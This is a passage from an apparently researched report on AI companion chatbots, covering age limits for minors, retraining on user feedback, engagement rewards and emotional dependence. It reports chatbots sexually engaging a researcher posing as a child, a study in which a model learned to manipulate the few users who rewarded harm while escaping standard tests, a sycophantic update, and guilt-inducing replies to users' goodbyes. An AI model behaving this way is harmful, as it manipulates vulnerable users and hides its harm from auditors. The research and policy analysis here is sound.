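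The future of the checks is also uncertain. *An Update on Character.ai*, the company's post about the bankruptcy, covers subscriptions and data but does not mention minors or age checks. The attorneys general therefore had good reason to ask the court to protect the limits on minors.

### What testers posing as children met

Researchers can pose as children to learn what happens to a child who gets onto a platform. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by Brinsa, describes one such conversation on Character.AI, which is quoted in a public bankruptcy filing. The researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and the character, Kai, said he was 21. After the platform filtered one message in a sexual exchange, Kai tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat, although the conversation was already private.

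The filter worked on one message but did not end the exchange. Preventing this failure did not require the October 2025 restrictions, since Character.AI's policy already barred 12-year-olds.

Campaigners had reached a similar conclusion before the ban. According to ParentsTogether, a campaign group for parents, research by Common Sense Media, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether's sister organisation confirmed "alarming risks" to children on Character.AI. All three groups campaign for stronger protections, so their tests were probably designed to find problems. Such tests are a fair check on a safeguard, but they don't give a good estimate of what an average teenager sees.

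Some teenagers describe the same failure without any researcher involved. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user wrote that they told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching of their character. A service that relies on birthdates could at least treat such a statement as a reason to check the account.

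A separate teen product does not guarantee teenagers' safety either. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, describes ChatGPT for Teens, a version of OpenAI's general assistant launched on 19 August 2026 with filters for content promoting self-harm, violence and eating disorders. In October, Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) quotes Common Sense Media's finding that the chatbot did not reliably recommend a hotline or professional to teenagers in crisis.

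Brinsa also reports a test of ChatGPT's parental alerts in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but a parent who receives no alert may conclude that nothing is wrong and not ask questions they might have asked without the tool.

### Where the excluded users went

Some users whom Character.AI excluded moved to other companion apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of platforms and interviewed four developers of small ones. After the ban, many teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and developers replied with links to their own apps.

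Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau: "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were aged "16 to 25, give or take". Noé Campo used a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to promote Seewa AI, his one-man service. Minh Luong said that users came to his platform, OpenCharacter, from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", and that he gained the first 10,000 largely by commenting on Reddit.

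Many of the platforms did not ask for verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. The Bureau found a character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and another, an uncle, offering a "forbidden" love. OpenCharacter let users bring their own language models, including open-source ones with their safety training removed. Luong found some of the resulting conversations disturbing. He believed his users were fairly young, but the platform collected no data on age.

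This is good evidence that displacement happens, but weak evidence of its scale. The developers had a commercial interest in reporting large numbers of new users, and none had verified how many were minors. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter about 100,000, compared with more than 20 million a month on Character.AI. Larger uncensored services may have gained far more users than these small ones.

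Whether a ban reduces total harm depends on how many of the excluded teenagers move to another app and how much more harmful that app is. Suppose 20 of every 100 move and use the new app as much as they used the old one, while the rest stop using companions. The new app would have to be five times as harmful per hour to cancel out the benefit of the ban. If 50 moved, it would have to be only twice as harmful.

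The effect of a ban also depends on how much protection teenagers had before it. The easiest to exclude were those who had given Character.AI their real age, and they had been using the stricter model with fewer characters. For them, an app with no filters could easily be five times worse. Those who had lied about their age were already talking to the adult model, so they had less protection to lose. A ban is therefore most likely to backfire when it catches mostly honest users, so whether it helps depends heavily on how good the age checks are.

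### The dispute over bans

People who favour a ban point to what companions have said to minors about sex and self-harm, and to how often filters failed to stop it. One adult interviewed by Eom and colleagues supported age restrictions because adults can recognise when a conversation becomes inappropriate and steer away, while "kids can't do that". Child-safety advocates welcomed Character.AI's age limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but the announcement raised questions about how age verification would work. ParentsTogether called the age limit an important recognition of the risks but complained that enforcement was unclear. Koh argues that governments should require age checks.

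Character.AI's history gives this side some support. The company had a separate model for minors, the largest safety team of the four firms and advice from outside experts, yet it still stopped offering minors open-ended chat. The lawsuits may have influenced that decision more than the failures of its filters did, but either way the company concluded that it could not offer teenagers this product at an acceptable risk.

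Ambrose (2026) makes the opponents' most detailed case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent cases call for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying social media policies such as bans and universal age verification. She says these policies cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without addressing particular harms.

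Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a device as belonging to a child, when setting it up or later. The operating system would pass this signal to apps and websites, and any that served age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from that content. Parents would do this once per device, adults would not have to prove anything, and chatbot firms would collect no additional personal information. She would combine the flag with parental controls over time, privacy and content, and with measures for children who express suicidal thoughts.

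This is clearly better for adults' privacy than sending selfies and passports to a checking company, but it depends on parents. In the Australian survey, fewer than half the parents of children who used companion chatbots knew about it, and a parent who doesn't know about an app has less reason to set a flag. Apple's checks had the same limitation in 2025. Making the flag the default on devices sold for children would help, but many teenagers have an ordinary phone or an old one from a relative.

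The flag would also not settle the dispute over bans, because lawmakers would still have to decide what an app must withhold once the flag identifies a user as a child. They could require the app to block only sexual role-play, or every companion.

### What users say about restrictions

Teenagers who object to bans often accept some limits. Namvarpour and colleagues took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts and paraphrased the ones they published so that nobody could trace the writers. One user argued that many teenagers use companions for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments rather than for sex. Another wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users. A third said they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health because they were a minor.

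Age checks also bothered some users. One left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they feared hackers and being identified. A firm trying to exclude minors may count that as a success, but an adult with the same fear would leave too, and a teenager who leaves may well choose an app that does not check ages.

These posts show what some teenagers lose, but not how many teenagers lose it. The language model only estimated the writers' ages, although in a check of 1,000 posts it was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a writer a teenager. People who miss a service are also the most likely to write about it. One user in the same study had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Supporters of a ban could cite this as a reason to keep teenagers away, and opponents could cite it as a reason not to remove a companion suddenly.

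The 20 adults whom Eom and colleagues interviewed were divided on age verification. One, who worked with teenagers, did not believe it would keep them out, because "teenagers always do" find a way. All the interviewees came from Reddit communities about AI companions and were still attached to the technology, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. Their concern about evasion is reasonable, but age checks can be worthwhile without stopping every teenager, since many will not bother to use an adult's face to pass one.

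The evidence supports strict age limits on sexual role-play, which clearly harms minors and which few people argue is valuable to them. It is less clear that teenagers should lose every kind of companion. A service limited to creative writing and ordinary conversation, with strong crisis support, might be better for a lonely 16-year-old than an adult app or nothing. No firm in the Australian inquiry has yet shown that it can run such a service safely. If a firm withdraws companions from teenagers who rely on them, it should give them more help and more time than Character.AI, which gave them 27 days.

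Australia's codes similarly regulate features according to risk. Services must use age assurance for the riskiest functions, such as those that could generate pornography. Medium-risk services without age assurance must provide extra protections for children. Companies could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

Such penalties are a serious threat to a company with a local business, but they are harder to enforce against a lone developer in another country. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16. He told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away.

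## What happens when models are retrained on users' conversations?

A companion service that retrains its model on users' conversations runs a loop. Suppose Theo's user tells him again that nobody talked to her at school. He replies that she doesn't need those people, and she gives the reply four stars. Firms differ in what they do next, but the usual steps are these:

1. The service saves her message, Theo's reply and her reaction. A reaction can be a star rating, an edit to the reply, a request for a different reply, or simply whether she wrote back.
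2. Filters remove conversations that the firm doesn't want to train on.
3. The firm turns the rest into training material. It can use the replies as examples for the model to imitate, or use the reactions to train a reward model.
4. The firm updates the language model, or uses the reward model to choose among candidate replies.
5. The new system talks to users, and their conversations become the material for the next round.

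Errors can build up when developers retrain a model on its own conversations with users. Most replies in the logs come from the current model, so a model that agrees too readily produces a training set full of agreement. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain Chai's models this way. In their "data fly-wheel", the latest conversations would update the language model and the reward model in turn.

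This kind of training is different from memory, though people often confuse the two. The saved facts that let Theo remember his user's dog do not change the model or affect other users.

Fine-tuning on everyone's conversations changes the model itself. If enough users reward replies that disparage their friends, characters may start to disparage other users' friends too. To undo fine-tuning, a firm has to go back to an earlier version of the model. A reward model is a separate program. In 2023, Chai used its reward model only to choose among replies, so the firm could have switched it off without changing the language model.

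### Does retraining make a chatbot safer?

In Chai's safety framework, Lu and colleagues present frequent retraining as a safety measure because it helps the model keep up with changes in users' language and topics. This is partly right, since a model trained two years earlier may take new slang for self-harm literally. Chub AI, which told eSafety that it had added no new fine-tuning data since 2023, could have this problem.

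But a model that interprets users' messages more accurately doesn't necessarily give replies that are better for them, because fine-tuning on conversations makes it produce more replies like the ones in those conversations, good or bad. A firm can also keep up with new slang by retraining only its safety classifiers, without changing users' companions. Chai and Character.AI both told eSafety that they retrained classifiers when red-teaming revealed a failure, though Character.AI also adjusted the models themselves.

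Chai has come close to testing the safety argument in its own research. For *Safer Conversational AI*, Lu and colleagues compared five versions of the chatbot. They gave three of them extra training on users' rewrites of replies, and removed the unsafe rewrites for only one of the three. They gave each version to a separate group of new users and counted how many returned after 30 days.

| Version | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days, compared with the original |
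|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| With safer literature added | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| With safer literature and filtered rewrites | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| With safer literature and all rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a moderation layer in use | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Training on all the users' rewrites lowered the chatbot's safety score from 60.0% to 45.7%, below the original model's score. When Chai first removed the rewrites it considered unsafe, training raised the score to 70.2%. The test used rewrites rather than whole conversations, but there is no obvious reason to expect unfiltered conversations to do better.

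Lu and colleagues' main conclusion is that some moderation can raise retention, the share of users who come back. The best evidence is in the last two rows, because both use the same language model. For every 100 users who would have come back without moderation, about 105 came back with it. This is encouraging because firms often worry that moderation will drive users away.

However, filtering the training data seems to have had the opposite effect, because the version trained on all the rewrites kept more users than the filtered version. The filtered version was also trained on fewer examples, which could explain the gap. Lu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error for any of these figures. In Irvine and colleagues' study, with at least 10,000 users in each group, the margins were about 4.5 points either way, so differences of seven points could be largely due to chance.

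Retention is also a poor measure of whether the chatbot was good for its users. A user who comes back on day 30 because she enjoys the stories counts the same as one who has stopped seeing her friends. The safety score doesn't distinguish between them either, because it comes from a classifier for toxic language, and a character can encourage isolation without using any.

### How a reward for long conversations can go wrong

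Irvine and colleagues trained their reward model on labels that required no human judgment. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, and as unengaging if it was the last reply in the conversation. The reward model estimated the probability that the user would continue after a new reply. Chai's system generated four candidate replies each time and displayed the highest-scoring one.

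This rule counts the end of every conversation as a failure, so a character that wishes a tired user good night gets the same label as one that bores her until she closes the app.

Suppose a user writes that it is late and she ought to sleep. The candidate replies are a kind one, "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow goes better," and a clinging one, "Already? I get so lonely when you leave." Suppose also that in the logs, 10% of users wrote back after similar kind replies and 40% after similar clinging ones (all numbers here are invented). The reward model would score the kind reply at about 0.10 and the clinging reply at about 0.40, so the user would see the clinging one.

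If users who write back send six more messages on average, 100 such conversations would produce 240 extra messages with the clinging reply and 60 with the kind one, a difference of 1.8 messages per conversation. If conversations had averaged 20 messages, the firm would see a 9% improvement without anyone there having to ask for a clinging character. For every 100 people, 30 more would have stayed up when they meant to sleep.

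Irvine and colleagues did not report whether this happened at Chai, but they compared three versions of the chatbot that used different reward models with one that used none, following separate groups of new users for 30 days. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third predicted both.

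| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length is therefore a rather poor guide even to a firm's commercial interests. Chai could have chosen the reward for accepted replies and kept most of the gain in retention while hardly lengthening conversations.

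Users' star ratings were less useful. Chai asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so the reward model had little to learn from them. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, within the margin of error.

Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about five. A firm that wants longer conversations may therefore find its conversation logs more useful than a bigger reward model.

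The study did not measure whether the chosen replies were safe, or whether users slept less, felt lonelier or saw fewer people. Conversation length is also a crude measure of enjoyment, because conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by a second, even though the delay did not change what the replies said.

A different reward can distort conversations in the opposite direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's general assistant to earn the heart emojis that users can attach to replies. In a randomised test, the version with the strongest reward got 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. But it also said goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as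 likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn.

This fault is better than clinging when someone is trying to go to bed, but it could feel like rejection to someone who has just said she is unhappy.

### What filters remove

By the third quarter of 2025, retraining on users' conversations was normal practice among the firms in the Australian eSafety inquiry. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they used both individual and collective conversation histories to improve replies and fine-tune their models. Their use of individual histories may include chatbot memory as well as training, because eSafety asked about both a user's own history and all users' histories.

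Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all reported using filters for harmful content. Character.AI ran classifiers and language analysis tools on the fine-tuning data for all its models, looking for child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography. Chai said it removed harmful content "before it enters the training pipeline". It also penalised toxic replies during fine-tuning and used a "Family Friendly Score" to measure how often its models produced pornographic replies. Nomi used a classifier to detect child abuse material and self-harm when it trained on feedback, but did not mention pornography.

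Chub AI did not train on its users' chat histories, but it had fine-tuned 56% of its models on other data. It checked that data for child abuse material for only a few of those models and never checked it for self-harm or pornography, so the data could still have contained harmful material.

Filters like these work best on explicit content contained in a single message. Suppose a training set includes 1,000 replies that openly encourage self-harm and 20,000 that make users feel guilty for leaving. A classifier that catches 95% of the self-harm replies would leave 50 in the set. It would also leave nearly all 20,000 guilt-inducing replies, which fit none of the categories it detects. The model would then have far more examples of the subtler harm to imitate.

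If the firm cuts conversations into short pieces for training, a classifier may also miss gradual harm, such as the therapist character's changing position on Prozac.

A filter can also remove too much. If it deletes every conversation that mentions suicide, it also deletes those in which a character responded well, and the model loses its best examples of what to do. In *Safer Conversational AI*, Lu and colleagues left harmful content in the early training and filtered only the later stage, because a model that has never seen such content may repeat a user's harmful words back. Firms could also ask trained people to choose or write good replies to users in crisis, then add these to the training data.

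The problem with reward models comes more from what users liked than from what they said. Han and colleagues found that their reward model penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a response that refuses their request. Filtering the training data for this bias barely helped, so they added a separate reward for safety, but the safety score still fell somewhat when they rewarded hearts. A companion firm that trains on ratings would probably face the same conflict between ratings and safety whenever a character refuses a sexual request or declines to discuss methods of suicide.

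### Learning which users to manipulate

A model trained on user feedback may also learn to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with a small open model that had already undergone safety training. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and others preferred sensible advice. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the users' feedback.

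When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from information about their character and gave such encouragement only to them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This maximises approval because each kind of user gets replies they will rate highly.

The result matters especially for companion services, because months of conversations contain many clues about whether a user is dependent or easily persuaded. If the model behaves well with 98% of users, a firm that checks a random sample of conversations may conclude that there is no problem.

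Williams and colleagues also tried adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate travel-booking task, for example, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making the booking instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did not detect the model that targeted 2% of users.

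An important limitation is that the experiment used only simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. Simulated and real conversations may also diverge further as they go on. The experiment therefore cannot show how much manipulation a real service would produce. But its result requires only that a small minority of users reward replies that are bad for them, which is very likely in a service with millions of users.

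Another case involved real users, though without evidence of targeting. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had been trained with a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small trial had liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

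The trial is a warning to companion firms because they commonly judge a new model by whether users like it, which tends to favour models that flatter users.

### When a companion changes overnight

OpenAI restored the earlier version for its users within days. After Replika removed a feature that many users considered part of their relationship with the chatbot, they waited about seven weeks to get it back.

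On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content from the app. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka added age checks. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that it also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. After the change, companions that had flirted back the week before responded with "let's change the subject".

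Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Some wrote online of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version of their companion.

This change involved policy and filters and may not have involved retraining, but it shows what can happen when a firm alters a character that people are attached to. De Freitas and colleagues compared users' posts from before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They argue that users felt they had lost the original companion and were now talking to someone else. In a survey, 101 Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, which helps explain the reaction. Respondents were recruited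 from Replika Reddit groups, so the results probably overstate how attached the average user was.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a newer study by De Freitas's team, which covered Replika's change and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. The team analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people. After both updates, users expressed more negative feelings, more often described the change as a loss, and more often wanted the old version back.

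*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptions across several platforms using Reddit posts. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose more when the change removed or restricted features that supported users' relationships with their chatbots.

The updates fairly likely caused the rise in these posts, given its sudden timing. The number of people who suffered is harder to estimate, because upset users have more reason to post than contented ones, and a post about suicide does not establish a clinical diagnosis. Even a small share of users in serious distress is a good reason for a firm to plan an update carefully.

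Replika's change was meant to protect children, and such a safety measure may be urgent. Luka could perhaps have started with Italian accounts, explained the reason, and given adults elsewhere some warning. Telling users that the company had changed the rules would also have been kinder than leaving them with a companion that seemed to have lost interest.

Frequent retraining causes a less noticeable version of the same problem. Each round can slightly alter every character on the service, even if nobody decided to make any of them colder or more cheerful. In posts probably written by teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues found an account of a model update that changed the personality by which the user recognised the companion. Keeping the chat history does not solve this, because the new model may get the name of the user's dog right and still sound like a different person.

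Notice of model changes has improved somewhat. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test certain updates before release. But notice does not keep the old version available. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to, and moved them to newer ones. Eom and colleagues write that this erased conversational patterns users had developed and caused a backlash.

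Replika offered users access to an older version, which does more for them than an announcement but also preserves that version's faults. A firm should not keep running a model that encouraged users' suicidal thoughts just because people miss it. It can often fix such a fault by adding a check on replies, and wait to change the model that gives the character its voice until users have had time to prepare.

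*Identity Continuity* proposes letting users choose what an update should preserve, such as a familiar voice, shared memories or a style of conversation. The proposal rests on a theory about long-term relationships with robots, and nobody has yet tested it on companion apps. More simply, a firm could let users try the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, then ask them whether their chatbot still seemed like the same character before switching anyone over.

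## Do safeguards address emotional dependence?

Someone who grieves when an update changes her companion is attached to it, but she may not depend on it. A dependent user has trouble doing without the chatbot, and other people can often see the signs. She tries to cut down and fails, sees less of her friends, or becomes distressed when the service is down. These signs matter more than hours of use, because someone who chats for half an hour may show all of them, and a user who spends two hours a day on a fantasy story but stops easily shows none.

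Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, make a similar distinction between emotional dependence and problematic use. They measured emotional dependence as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and used a separate scale for problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. They also point to research on video games in which intensely involved players were better off than lonely people who played casually.

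Some users recognise signs of dependence in themselves. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) wrote that relying on chatbots for support was "hindering my ability to seek help from friends, family, or professionals". JCOTS describes a study of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers, whose creative play or search for support sometimes led to obsessive use, withdrawal symptoms, lost sleep and worse schoolwork.

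### Why content filters miss it

Suppose a user comes home each evening and writes to Theo, a companion chatbot, "Back! Tell me something funny." Theo tells her a joke, and they chat until midnight. After three months, she has stopped seeing the cousin she used to visit on Fridays. A moderator could read every message without finding anything to block.

Emotional dependence shows in a user's pattern of use and in what she has given up. A companion chatbot service stores the time of each message, so it could notice that a student now writes at 3 a.m. on school nights, or that she says goodbye and returns within minutes. It cannot see what she has given up. Checking only message times would also flag a nurse who works night shifts, so the service would do better to ask users how things are going than to assume they have a problem. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required chatbot operators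 to identify users who were becoming dependent and to reduce the risk, but lawmakers sent it to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study.

### What the apps do to keep people coming back

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues inspected Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu. One researcher recorded the screen while following a script through sign-up, free use and paid use. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two researchers independently annotated the free and paid stages of each app, then compared notes.

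They recorded 276 dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Many concerned money, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The features most relevant to dependence were borrowed from games. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. These apps also tracked the "relationship" in levels, and higher levels could unlock more "intimacy" with the character. Linky also had slot-machine games. All five apps nudged users to return regularly, for example with messages expressing worry about their absence.

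The researcher also told each character that the user was about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but then walked away.

The counts mean little, because a small "X" and a companion that pleads each count as one dark pattern. The annotators also disagreed about 23 of the 276, usually over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative. The study is good evidence that popular apps contain these features, but it did not test whether the features make anyone dependent.

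### When a user says goodbye

Controlled experiments have tested one of these techniques. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. Heavy users therefore give an app more chances to respond to a goodbye.

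The team then held 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the character and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
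| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% average that De Freitas and colleagues report leaves out Flourish, a wellness app they chose as a contrast. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%. They take the high rates after only four exchanges as a sign that clinging replies are part of the apps' default behaviour. That seems likely, but it doesn't mean that each firm wrote them. A model can learn such replies from romantic fiction or from being rewarded for engagement, and on three of the apps the researchers randomly chose popular characters, which may have had clingy personalities. Flourish's result suggests that a firm can avoid the problem whatever the cause.

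To find out whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (The plain goodbye was worded a little more coolly in that study.)

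| Jessie's reply | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
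| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but this was from a very low base, since people who got a plain goodbye hardly wrote anything more. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds, which is very little for one evening, though a daily user would get many such replies.

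People stayed out of curiosity when promised one more thing, and partly out of anger after the other replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 participants who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

In a further experiment, the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. None of the experiments covers a relationship of several months. Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it might well affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

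### Does companion use make people lonelier?

The evidence that some users become dependent is fairly strong, but nobody knows how many do or how often the chatbot is the cause. The most direct trial of a companion app, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, it found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

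The trial is good evidence that Replika does not make most people dependent within three weeks, but much weaker evidence about the people most at risk. With roughly 90 participants in each group, it could easily have missed an average effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. If Replika made 2% of people seriously dependent, only about two participants would have been affected. Participants also came from a paid research panel, whereas many real users look for a companion because they are lonely.

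Guingrich and Graziano did find that, within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. This measure recorded the size of the effect, but not whether it was good or bad.

Fang and colleagues ran a larger trial with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the topics were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. On average, participants became slightly less lonely (a change of 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) but also socialised slightly less with other people (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). The trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so these changes could reflect the season.

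Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up worse off on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. In the statistical model, the coefficients for daily time were:

- 0.10 for emotional dependence
- 0.04 for problematic use
- 0.03 for loneliness
- −0.05 for socialising

These links are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so people having a bad month may have used it more.

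The differences between randomly assigned conditions were also small. Compared with open conversation, personal topics left people slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). An expressive voice left them less dependent than text did (−0.11). However, these comparisons adjust for time spent, and people given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. The comparisons therefore leave out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking, which is the effect that matters most here. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among people who used it longest.

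Other studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that companions relieved loneliness largely because users felt heard. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* wrote that the characters "make it easier to get through each day", even without a real connection. Such benefits may not last. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained for mental health treatment in which depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

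Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. Other users find it painful to turn to a chatbot for comfort. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI companion that they were sad to be confiding in it "because it feels like I have no one else".

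JCOTS found little population-wide evidence about causes, including the role of particular design features. It attributes this to short studies, small or unrepresentative samples and products that keep changing. One study it describes analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them, and found pervasive flattery and professions of affection. Users who came to no harm may have received similar messages, so the study doesn't show that these messages caused the harm.

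The two trials make it unlikely that a few minutes of chatbot use a day does much harm to the average adult. They are weak evidence about lonely teenagers who talk to one character for three hours a night, and researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to do that. Firms could learn more by testing safeguards, since they can randomly give some users a break reminder or a plainer goodbye message without exposing anyone to additional risk.

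### Time notices and break reminders

Character.AI's under-18 service notified users after an hour. California requires a break reminder every three hours for minors. JCOTS recommends one every two hours for all users, and also suggests ending each session with a summary of the time spent.

These measures are easy to implement and probably harmless. They could help people who have lost track of time, but dependent users often know how long they have been chatting and have already tried to stop, and the notice leaves them to do that on their own.

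The three-hour interval also seems too long. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would probably never have appeared, even though time spent was already linked to dependence. People use companions for longer outside experiments, but someone who opens the app for many ten-minute sessions a day could avoid every reminder if the clock restarts each time.

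JCOTS criticizes firms for providing little information on how well their voluntary safeguards work. One test would compare users who get a reminder with users who don't, counting how many in each group close the app within five minutes and how many return within an hour.

### Telling users that the chatbot is an AI

Google periodically reminds users under 18 that its general assistant is not human, and several states require companion services to make similar statements. These measures are meant to make people less attached by reminding them what they are talking to.

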